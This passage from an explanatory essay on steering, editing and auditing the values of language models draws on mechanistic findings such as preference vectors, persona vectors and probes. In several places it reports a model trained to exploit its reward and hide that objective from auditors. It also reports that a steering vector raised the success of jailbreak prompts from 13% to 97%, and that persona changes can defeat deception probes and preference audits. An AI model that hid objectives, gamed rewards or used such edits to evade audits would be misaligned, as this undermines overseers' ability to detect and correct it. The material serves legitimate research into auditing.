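Gemma probably evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, and then uses it to begin the answer. Changing the activations at the task tokens at layer 32 comes too late, because much of the information has already moved. By layer 35 the model has used the information at the end-of-turn token, so changing it no longer affects the answer, although a probe can still decode preferences there.

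Some of the information the model gathers at this token is about position. In a smaller follow-up, the transplant reversed 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks, and 31% when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. Part of the signal must therefore represent something like "choose the second one". The rest worked only when the original tasks were present.

The fly's output neurons also send their signals to other neurons, which combine them with innate preferences and influence later learning. So the preference vector and an output neuron are alike in that later stages use their signals. They differ in that Gemma's signal appears in the middle of the network, in a residual stream that dozens of later layers can read, while an output neuron is a separate cell with its own connections.

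### Removing the vector

The preference vector meets two of the three criteria for an engram, since it accompanies the preference and artificially adding it produces the preference. It fails the third, which is that removing it should remove the preference. When Gilg and colleagues deleted the vector's direction from every token's activity, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs, even when they deleted it at layer 23.

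The model probably has other ways to reach the same choice. The researchers trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The later probes predicted preferences on topics from training almost as well as the first, but failed on topics left out of training. The first direction seems to be the most general signal of preference, while others carry information about particular topics.

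In a control test, deleting a random direction changed more choices than deleting the preference vector, with agreement falling to between 75% and 96%. This is difficult to explain because Gemma's residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so a random direction should usually contain very little of the activity. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the random deletions disturbed other directions the model uses. They tried only five random directions. Deleting a larger set of preference-related directions would be a better test.

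In the fly, by contrast, blocking the γ1 output neuron clearly impaired memory, although blocking most of the others did not.

### One vector, several characters

A model that plays different characters could have a separate preference signal for each. Gilg and colleagues tested this with the default assistant and six characters they created with prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character.

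The evil character's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. If the probe trained on the assistant only detected what the assistant would like, its output should also have correlated with the evil character's utilities at about −0.15. The correlation was instead +0.24 when the probe was applied to Gemma's activity while it played the evil character. This is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but it has the opposite sign. In all 42 combinations of one character's probe with another character's activity, the probe's correlation was higher than the correlation between the two characters' utilities.

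The characters' preferences are only partly represented in the same way. When a probe trained on one of the six prompted characters was applied to another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the second character's preferences, but at 0.67 with the first's.

Steering with the assistant's vector transferred more cleanly, moving the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 5% to 95% across the six characters. The vector could make the evil character choose a helpful task, so it doesn't just make the model follow its character's instructions more closely. In open-ended conversation, adding the vector made the evil character more evil but did not make the assistant evil. The vector therefore seems to represent what is good from the current character's point of view.

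Changing the persona changes the features φ(x) but leaves the readout w roughly the same. A new persona could therefore reverse a model's preferences, so the results of an audit that tests only the default assistant may not hold for other personas.

This may not hold for every fine-tuned persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant beat the baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters that Gilg and colleagues tested. But when they trained Qwen to behave like a sadist, probes hardly transferred between the sadist and the assistant in either direction, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. Perhaps that training created partly new preference features. Qwen, the larger model, may also keep its personas more separate.

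### Directions for the character itself

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which represent a character trait rather than how much a character likes an option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that researchers find one by starting from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and subtracting a model's average activity without the trait from its average activity with it. Measuring activity along this vector can show whether the trait is becoming stronger, and subtracting the vector can suppress the trait. The size of activity varies between layers and over training, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sets the steering strength as a fraction of that size, as Gilg and colleagues did.

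*The Assistant Axis* (2026) extended the method to 275 characters and found that a few directions captured much of the structure among them. One of these directions, the Assistant Axis, relates to how closely the model resembles its default assistant. Post-training appears to tie models only loosely to the assistant end of the axis, so they can drift into other characters.

Like an output neuron, a persona vector biases behaviour, but it doesn't compare options. It is more like g(x), the context term in shard theory's equation. Pushing a model towards an evil persona might therefore reverse the preference vector's scores for many tasks at once.

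### Expecting success is different from liking

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, describe "value neurons" that seem at first to be close counterparts of the fly's output neurons. But "value" here has its meaning from reinforcement learning, the reward a system can expect from its current state. For a maths problem that is either right or wrong, this is

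V(s) = P(the final answer will be correct, given the text so far)

A model might be almost certain to spell "cat" correctly and still prefer another task.

Xu and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe to predict this quantity from the residual stream. They then dropped the coordinates the probe weighted least. With fewer than 1% of the coordinates left, the probe predicted about as well as before. The "neurons" are these remaining coordinates, fewer than 36 in a model with 3,584.

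The probe made its predictions before the model began to answer, and they were modestly accurate. It ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two tests. Guessing would give 50%, and predicting from the question's length alone gave 62%.

Setting the coordinates to zero had a much larger effect. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition maths questions. Xu and colleagues zeroed 1% of its coordinates, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also zeroed random coordinates and ones chosen by Wanda, a method for finding influential parts of a network.

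| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random coordinates zeroed | Wanda's choices zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Such a large drop does not show that the model needs an estimate of its own success, because a few coordinates in a residual stream can carry unusually large numbers, and removing them may disrupt the whole network whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues mention this possible confound, and also that a probe trained on different answers might select different coordinates. They compared the value neurons with four kinds of unusually large or influential components. Removing those components instead left accuracy at 65.8% or higher, which counts against the first confound, but they made this comparison only in layer 2.

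They also found that zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy on school maths problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, while scores on two tests of factual knowledge changed by less than four points. This could mean that these neurons have a special role in reasoning, but general damage could produce the same pattern because maths solutions are longer than factual answers. If the damage added a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a five-token answer would avoid one 99% of the time, but a 500-token solution only 37% of the time.

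The comparison with the fly is therefore weaker than the names suggest. Flies with a blocked γ1 neuron still sensed smells and shocks normally and lost mainly a learned preference, while the Qwen model lost much of its ability to reason. Xu and colleagues also describe "dopamine neurons", whose activity follows changes in V(s) as the model works. Dopamine changes synapses in a fly, but these coordinates do not change the model's weights.

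Many of the value neurons existed before reinforcement learning. If the base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning each have 36 value neurons, the reported overlap means they share about 16. Two random sets of that size would usually share none or one.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested the difference between success and liking more directly. They built a direction by comparing a model's activity just after it satisfied a hidden rule with its activity just before, in conversations where it was trying to guess the rule. Pushing Qwen3-8B up this direction made it less likely to go back and correct itself on maths problems, and pushing it down made it more likely. But pushing one option in a list up the direction did not make the model choose that option more often. By contrast, raising a task's score on the preference vector makes Gemma choose that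 task.

Training can connect the two signals. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to favour a particular word. The favoured word then scored highest on the success direction in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When told to use their favoured word for naming things in code, the models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they did when steered to be more confident. This change in how they wrote code is the kind of side effect that a shared feature would produce.

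### Human values, with and without a prompt

Other researchers have looked for broad human values, using a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The theory groups ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and security, into four dimensions.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, searched for neurons associated with each dimension. Their neurons are units inside the multilayer perceptrons, unlike the residual-stream coordinates that Xu and colleagues studied. They gave a model descriptions of a value or its opposite, asked it about everyday situations, and calculated for each neuron

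δ = P(active with the value) − P(active with its opposite)

They selected neurons with a δ of at least 3 percentage points in either direction. To strengthen a value, they multiplied the activity of its neurons by 1 + γδ, with γ = 2, and suppressed the neurons for its opposite. A neuron with δ = 0.1 would become 20% more active. Another language model scored the resulting answers as expressing the value more strongly.

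These neurons may respond partly to the description in the prompt. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) separated values that models express without special instructions (intrinsic) from those they express because a prompt tells them to (prompted). The researchers collected answers to more than 26,000 real user questions and sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. They used the difference in average activity between the two groups to get one intrinsic and one prompted vector for each value.

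The two vectors partly overlapped, so Han and colleagues isolated what was unique to each by removing the part that lay along the other. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B while it rated, on a six-point scale, how well descriptions of people matched it.

| Steering vector | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 |
| Prompted | +2.44 |
| Only the part unique to intrinsic values | +0.23 |
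| Only the part unique to prompted values | +1.31 |

The intrinsic vector worked mainly through the part it shared with the prompted one. The prompted vector also contained a component that was similar for all ten values and promoted obedience to instructions in general. On one test, adding the average difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors to Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from 13.3% to 97.2%. A vector for the value "security" built only from prompted answers could therefore make the model more likely to give harmful answers.

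Schwartz's theory arranges the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The shared directions followed roughly the same arrangement. This suggests that the model has learned how the values relate, but it could have learned that from text about people without holding any of the values itself. These directions bias what a model expresses, as output neurons bias what a fly does. But they represent the content of a value, whereas an output neuron helps to signal whether the thing in front of the fly is good or bad.

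Han and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind these vectors. Each neuron in a perceptron reads the residual stream through one set of weights and writes to it along one direction, much as a rank-1 adapter does, so a single neuron can be both a readout and a feature.

### When choices begin to depend on valence

Experiments on a finished model cannot show whether training created a preference signal or only made choices depend on one that already existed. Berg and Kaiser examined this question in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), using versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of training.

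Researchers made a valence vector by subtracting a model's average activity on passages about negative states, such as dread, from its average activity on passages about positive ones, such as contentment. They had the model "visit" two meaningless zones and steered it along this vector in one of them. They then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

In one version of the experiment, the model wrote its descriptions of the zones without steering. The researchers added the vector only while the model reprocessed this fixed text, so the words were identical in every condition. Steering could therefore affect the later choice only through the KV cache, where a transformer keeps what its attention modules computed for earlier tokens. The model was still more likely to choose a zone after positive steering on its description, and less likely after negative steering.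 This effect was clear in five of seven models, but not in Gemma-3-27B, even though the preference vector controls that model's choices well.

The procedure resembles pairing a smell with a reward, but the models stored the association in temporary activity instead of changed weights. The association was also tied more to the zone than to the visitor. Steering during a described visit by someone called Maya affected the model's own choice about as much as steering during a visit by the model itself.

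The valence vectors from the different training stages pointed in almost the same direction, so the representation was largely in place after pretraining. But the base model's choices hardly depended on it, and the dependence was still small after supervised fine-tuning. It grew mainly during DPO. In the simplest version of the earlier equation, the feature φ stayed much the same while its weight w increased, which is the mixture that seemed likely at the outset.

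The base model also responded little to visible differences between the descriptions, so part of the increase may come from the model learning to answer this kind of question at all. This is less likely to explain the growth during DPO, because supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to follow instructions.

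## What does this mean for editing a model's values?

Suppose an engineer wants an assistant to be keener on gardening questions or to write in a warmer tone. As in the fruit example, the edit should disturb little else if it changes a readout, but it should also affect other behaviour if it changes a shared feature. The equation y = w · φ(x) makes these predictions more precise.

### Two ways to make a model like gardening

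Let y be how much the model favours a task, and let z = u · φ(x) be another output that uses the same features, such as the length of its answers. The engineer wants to raise y by δ for one gardening question, x₀. The smallest change to the readout that does this is

Δw = δ φ(x₀) / ‖φ(x₀)‖²

For any other question x, y then changes by δ (φ(x₀) · φ(x)) / ‖φ(x₀)‖², while z stays the same. Alternatively, the engineer could keep the readout and add a fixed vector to the features. The smallest vector that raises y by δ is

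Δφ = δ w / ‖w‖²

This raises y by δ wherever the engineer applies it, but it also changes z by δ (u · w) / ‖w‖².

A readout edit therefore also affects similar inputs, while a feature edit also affects similar outputs. If a houseplant question has an overlap of 0.6 with the gardening question, the readout edit makes the model's answers about houseplants more enthusiastic by 0.6δ. If u and w have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the feature edit changes the length of answers by 0.3δ.

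A small edit can work under either hypothesis, because each edit is a single vector. It would have to be larger if the model had no suitable feature or stored several copies of the preference. In new contexts, the readout edit may fail if φ(x) changes too much, which a change of persona can cause, and the feature edit may fail if later layers use the feature differently.

The two-weight network from earlier, f(x) = w₂w₁x, shows how easily an old value might return. The weight w₁ builds the feature and w₂ reads it out. If further training rewards the old behaviour, the output at first recovers at a rate proportional to w₁² + w₂². The table shows two edits that weaken a preference equally.

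| | Feature, w₁ | Readout, w₂ | Output for x = 1 | Rate of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Weaken only the readout | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| Weaken both | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The two edited models behave identically, but the old preference returns about five times faster in the first, because the feature is still at full strength.

Training on unrelated tasks should also be more likely to undo an edit that weakens a shared feature than an edit to the readout. Weakening a shared feature causes errors in every other output that uses it, while a readout edit causes no such errors. Ordinary training would correct the errors by restoring the feature, and the old preference would come back with it.

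### A steering vector is a change of bias

A linear layer turns its input h into Wh + b, where the bias b is a fixed list of numbers. Steering the layer's output along v with strength c gives

(Wh + b) + cv = Wh + (b + cv)

The layer would produce this same output if its bias were b + cv. Many language models have no bias terms, but an engineer can add one.

The new bias shifts the output by the same amount for every input. Adding the rank-1 term c v aᵀ to W instead shifts the output by c (a · h) v, which depends on the input, as with the earlier edits to attention heads.

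Suppose v makes the tone warmer, and a · h is 2 for a letter of condolence and 0 for instructions on filing taxes. The bias would make both texts warmer, while the weight change would affect only the letter. Adding r such weight changes together gives a LoRA adapter of rank r.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats steering, LoRA and ordinary weight tuning as versions of this operation. In a layer with as many inputs as outputs, a steering vector has half as many adjustable numbers as even a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

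*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the match is exact for one linear layer but not for a whole transformer block. In simplified form, a block outputs x + F(x), where x is the incoming residual stream and F(x) is what the perceptron adds. Changing the perceptron's output weights can rescale F(x) but not x. Steering after the addition can rescale the sum but can't separate its parts if they point the same way. An engineer would then need both methods to get 2x + 3F(x).

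Very small edits can work almost as well as full fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent shifts after every block, using at most 0.04% as many numbers as the model has weights. Average accuracy on six reasoning and comprehension tests came within a percentage point of full fine-tuning. One fixed vector per block did worse, losing between 1.7 and 4.7 points on average in four models. In one of them, it lost 11.8 points on a test that requires combining information from distant parts of the input. A fixed shift may be enough to change a model's tone, but not behaviour that requires a different computation for each input.

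### Why pushing harder stops working

Xu, Wu and colleagues also measured what happens as an edit gets stronger. They compared pairs of answers that differed only in whether they expressed a target concept, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. They defined "preference" as how much more probable the model made the first answer than the second, and "utility" as the total probability of the pair, which falls when a model starts to produce nonsense.

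With all three kinds of edit, preference first rose in proportion to the strength m, then levelled off, while utility was highest near m = 0. The researchers explain this by supposing that later layers can only interpret activity close to what they met in training. If D(m) is how well they can interpret the edited activity, then

preference = (αm + β) D(m) + constant

where α measures how well the edit lines up with the preference and β reflects the preference before the edit. Utility depends on D(m) alone. In this example, α is 1, β and the constant are 0, and D(m) = 1/(1 + m²/16).

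| Strength, m | D(m) | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

Edits at strengths 2 and 8 produce the same preference, but the stronger edit does far more damage. Curves of this kind fitted most of the measurements closely, though they have several adjustable parameters, so the fit only modestly supports the explanation.

How an engineer finds an edit seems to matter more than whether the edit is a vector, an adapter or a weight change. Researchers tested edits for ten concepts in Gemma-2-9B, giving each answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and following instructions. With a training method designed to protect the model's utility, a vector scored 1.65, an adapter 1.64 and a weight change 1.62. A vector made simply by subtracting average activities scored about 1.06.

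### From weights to vectors

Since a small weight change acts like a shift in activity, an engineer can turn one into the other. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, fine-tuned adapters for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They multiplied each adapter by a strength s and calculated how fast a layer's activity h changes as s rises from zero. The average over many prompts gives the steering vector:

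v = average of ∂h/∂s at s = 0

This is a straight-line approximation, and its error grows roughly with the square of s.

The table shows how often three small models adopted each style, alone or combined with the others. The vectors acted at one layer, while the merged adapters acted at every layer.

| Style | Steering vector | Merged adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 19.8% | 74.8% |
| Bullet points | 65.9% | 94.4% |
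| Archaic language | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| Average | 46.4% | 79.9% |

The best conventional steering method averaged 30.3%, so starting from trained weights helped. Analogies lost the most in the conversion, perhaps because an analogy has to suit the question and averaging over prompts removes whatever depends on the question. Using only one layer must also cause some of the loss.

### From vectors to weights

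Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, go the other way. They start with a steering vector v and make a separate rank-1 edit to each attention head and perceptron neuron that writes into the residual stream. If a component has output weights W and average input μ, its alignment with the vector is

g = cosine similarity of v and Wμ

The edit adds λ v̂ k̂ᵀ to W, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. This makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already writes most strongly along v, in either direction. Its size is

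λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α control how large and how selective the edits are. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. The edit amplifies components that usually push towards v and weakens those that usually push against it.

In Llama-3-8B, this raised the share of questions on which the model preferred a true answer to a plausible false one from 40.3% to 53.1%. Average accuracy on unrelated maths, coding and common-sense tests fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. At equal accuracy on such tests, the edits improved truthfulness by 9.8% more than the best steering method. Fine-tuning on the same small dataset gave modest gains and usually reduced accuracy more than the edits did.

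Sun and colleagues also edited Qwen3-4B to shorten its reasoning. Its solutions to competition maths problems fell from about 6,700 tokens to 4,100, and 92.2% were correct. With a variant of the edit that barely shortened the solutions, 96.9% were correct.

The truthfulness edits were mostly to a few attention heads, while the edits for shorter reasoning changed many neurons across the network. When the researchers removed the rule that sets small edits to zero, Llama-3-8B preferred the true answer 58% of the time but scored zero on every other test, so an engineer who measured only truthfulness would have chosen a broken model.

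The same methods can weaken a model's safeguards as well as strengthen them, as Sun and colleagues warn.

### Steering three heads instead of the whole stream

A vector taken from the residual stream contains more than the intended trait, because the stream carries everything earlier layers have written to it. The vector can be written as v = t + n, where t is the trait direction and n is the sum of unrelated differences. Steering with strength c then changes another output, read along direction u, by c(u · t + u · n). Steering closer to where the trait first appears might remove much of the u · n term.

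*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six traits, including humour and passion. In Qwen2.5-7B, each trait's direction in the residual stream changed gradually across the early layers, turned sharply at one attention layer near layer 20, and then stayed stable. Three heads in layer 20 contributed strongly to all six traits. Llama-3.1-8B had three similar heads in layer 14.

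Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers calculated the average trait score each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this was 17.8 when they steered the residual stream after the perceptron and 60.7 when they steered only the three heads. In 12 tests of strengthening or suppressing a trait, steering the heads was the best of five options 11 times with Qwen and 9 times with Llama.

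Even when steering had made the model's writing incoherent, its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by less than half a percent for five of the six traits, so the problem was easy to miss.

Izawa and colleagues also tested the same heads by telling Qwen to adopt a trait, then setting the outputs of these heads and a few in two other layers to zero. The trait weakened sharply, but the text stayed coherent. Removing random heads had no such effect. These heads therefore passed a test that Gemma's preference vector failed. In two larger models, however, similar heads appeared in several layers.

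Although steering a few heads worked, edits elsewhere might work too. The researchers steered with simple differences in average activity, the same kind of rough vector that made the chosen heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* look more special than they were. Steering a few heads is a good way to use a rough vector, but its success is weaker evidence about where the trait is stored.

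### The best place to edit may not be where a fact is stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found in 2023 that locating where a model stores a fact did little to show where to change it, contrary to what engineers had expected. It tested 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. At the layer that engineers usually edited, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change (r = −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits succeeded, and adding the strength of the fact's trace raised this only to 94.8%.

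Tracing finds activity that helps the model recall the old fact, whereas an edit has to be made where a new signal can reach the output. When the researchers changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, the two results became related, but tracing was still a poor predictor of the best layer to edit.

Later work on models that fill in blanks showed that the relation varies between models. Gemma's preferences were also easiest to decode and to steer at different layers. An engineer would do better to try edits in several places and compare their side effects than to rely on a probe or a trace to choose where to edit.

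### What else changes

The derivation at the start predicts that steering one behaviour will change others whose readouts overlap with it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures this. For each behaviour, the researchers steered a model at five strengths, generated four answers to each prompt at each strength, and measured how quickly every other behaviour changed with steering strength. The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. If behaviours had entirely separate readouts and steering affected only one of them, the off-diagonal entries would all be close to zero.

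An engineer who tries to change only one of a model's values will often change others too. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along one of two cultural dimensions and found that they also moved along the other, by 72–81% as much as along the intended one. Values are correlated in people too, so the models may have learned this link from human writing.

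*SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering had its largest side effects on social behaviour and moral judgement, whichever behaviour the researchers targeted. These effects exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5% in two other models. Their direction was hard to predict. For example, steering models to invent fewer facts shifted political views in opposite directions in different models.

Shared features can also be useful. In *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), value vectors built from Chinese text also strengthened those values in five other languages, so an engineer would not need a separate edit for each language. But steering lowered the model's MMLU scores, most of all in the humanities. The researchers suggest that humanities questions are more closely related to social values.

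### Does the old value come back?

Most evidence on how long weight edits last concerns facts. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that later fine-tuning could undo an edited fact, even when the new data was unrelated to it. How well edits survived depended on the editing method. We would expect unrelated fine-tuning to undo an edit that had disturbed something other tasks need, but random drift in the weights could have the same effect.

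Whether an edit survives later training also depends on which weights that training changes. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning only the edited layers erased more edits than fine-tuning either the whole model or only the other layers. An engineer could therefore protect an edit by freezing the layers that contain it, though this would somewhat limit what the model can learn next.

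Ordinary training can also change a model's values unintentionally. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions that models took on contested topics. These positions changed quickly at the start of supervised fine-tuning, even though the data was meant to teach the models to follow instructions. Models trained on different datasets ended up with different values, and later preference training changed those values little. Fine-tuning on a new set of conversations might therefore undo an earlier change to a model's tone or interests.

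Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 that fine-tuned models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports their finding that models trained more towards a behaviour performed better at first but deteriorated faster under opposing training. More fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable way to make a value last.

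An edit can remain in a model after its old behaviour returns. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models towards a behaviour and then away from it until their scores matched the original model's. The models still gave the first set of training examples a higher probability than the original had, and those with more of the first training relearned the behaviour faster. In the two-weight network, this would happen if the second round of training reduced w₂ and left w₁ large. Flies also keep a learned dislike after extinction, although extinction works by adding an opposing memory.

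## What does this mean for auditing a model's values?

Two models can behave alike even though one would relearn an old preference much faster. Auditors, who check models for unwanted values, therefore look at a model's activity as well as its behaviour, often by training readouts called probes. The theory of random expansion gives them a reason to be careful with probes. A large random layer is useful to a fly because a readout can learn almost anything from it. For the same reason, a probe can learn almost anything from a large model's activity, including things the model never uses.

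### A probe that fits any labels

Suppose an auditor records 1,000 activations for each of 200 prompts, then flips a coin to label each prompt "liked" (+1) or "disliked" (−1). A linear probe fits these labels perfectly if its weights satisfy

w · h(x₁) = y₁, w · h(x₂) = y₂, …, w · h(x₂₀₀) = y₂₀₀

Fitting the probe means solving 200 equations with 1,000 unknown weights. Unless some of the activity vectors are linear combinations of others, infinitely many sets of weights solve the equations, whatever the labels are. The probe therefore gets all 200 prompts right even though the labels are random, but it gets only about half right on new prompts with new coin flips. If only the sign of the prediction has to be correct, a probe can usually fit random labels for almost 2,000 prompts, twice the number of dimensions.

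Testing the probe on new prompts exposes this kind of failure but can miss another. In Albus's exclusive-or example, four input patterns activated four different sets of expansion cells. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label these patterns as liked or disliked. A readout of the two raw inputs can learn 14 of them, and a readout of the expansion cells can learn all 16. Every new input is one of the same four patterns, so each of these readouts would also be right on new inputs. An auditor could therefore appear to find any of 16 different sets of likes and dislikes in this layer, although nobody trained it to have any of them.

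A probe that works on new cases shows that the information is available in the model's activity. The auditor needs to compare the probe with something else to find out whether the model learned to represent that information, or whether it uses it.

### Random labels and left-out topics

One comparison is with a probe trained on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a version of this comparison for ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which word had which tag.

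| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer can also memorise nearly all the random ones. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but the gap between its accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second.

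Other researchers soon questioned this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task hardly resembles language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompts predicted 74% of the random tags. This would make the probe look unselective, although other tests had suggested it was selective. The paper argues that a probe's success on random labels may not be due to the probe alone, since the representation may already contain what the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how short a description of the labels can be for someone who already has the activity. A probe that memorises the labels needs a long description, so it scores badly even when it is accurate.

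An auditor could adapt the control by giving each topic a random score and testing the probe on new tasks from the same topics. If the probe did well, it could be succeeding just by recognising topics. Leaving whole topics out of training removes that shortcut, and Gemma's preference vector still worked when researchers did this.

A preference probe can pass that test and still measure something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues found that the preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, with average scores about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model likes something. The vector also depended on which tasks the researchers used to find it. When they left out one of their five sources of tasks, the remaining tasks kept nearly the same utilities (r = 0.93), but the new vector had a cosine similarity of only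 about 0.7 with the old one.

### Repeating the analysis on an untrained network

Text has structure of its own, and a network can pass some of it on without having learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this could mislead people who use sparse autoencoders, the method that found the toxic persona in GPT-4o. They took trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, made copies with random weights, and trained autoencoders on both versions. A language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to guess which tokens activated that feature.

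In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. The random networks' features therefore seem to reflect regularities in the text. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may largely preserve the sparse structure of its input, or even add to it.

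The two kinds of network did differ in the range of tokens their features responded to. Features from the random networks usually responded to one token or a few, however deep the layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract ideas. The scores for descriptions did not reflect this difference. However, the scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess games.

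In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. The table compares these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions match the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
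| Single features detect known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Edits change the intended fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may train in something like the frozen-feature regime, where most of the improvement comes from small adjustments to random directions. Auditors often rely on interventions to confirm findings from a probe or feature. The editing result is a warning about this practice, because edits can succeed even when the features behind them are largely random.

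They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and others rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed the data fairly well. The recovered features were nearly all among the most common. An auditor who relied on this method could easily miss a value that a model rarely expresses.

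These results don't undermine every feature researchers have found. Adding the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o made it misaligned, which is evidence that this direction is meaningful even if many others in the dictionary mean little. But a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that the model learned it.

### Another character, another layer

A probe that works for the default assistant can mislead when the model plays another character. Suppose an auditor assumes that harmful requests always get low scores on Gemma's preference vector, and so flags any request that scores well below a harmless version of it. This test would usually flag harmful requests for the default assistant but miss them for the evil character, whose scores were reversed.

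Gilg and colleagues point out that probes for deception have a similar weakness. Researchers train them on examples from some set of characters, but a deployed model might deceive people while playing a very different character. The probe might then fail completely, as the assistant's probe did on the Qwen model trained to be a sadist.

A reversal in a probe's scores doesn't prove that the model's preferences have reversed. When Gilg and colleagues added an instruction to lie, a text encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed. The encoder has no preferences about what Gemma does, so the wording of the prompt was enough to reverse its scores.

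Auditors can also go wrong by inspecting only a reward model's head. The head is easy to inspect because it is a single list of weights, but those weights mean little without the layers below. A large weight on one coordinate might reward politeness or agreement with the user, depending on what the earlier layers encode there. Auditors therefore can't use the head alone to find the biases that a reward model inherits from pretraining.

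The last layers of a language model have the opposite problem. A probe can find a preference there after the model has finished using it, as in Gemma, so an auditor who inspected only these layers would find a record of the choice but miss the activity that controlled it.

### Looking for values that someone planted

Auditors can test their methods on models whose hidden values somebody else has planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit its reward and conceal that objective. Four human teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. But people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, and testing on one model can't show which methods work in general.

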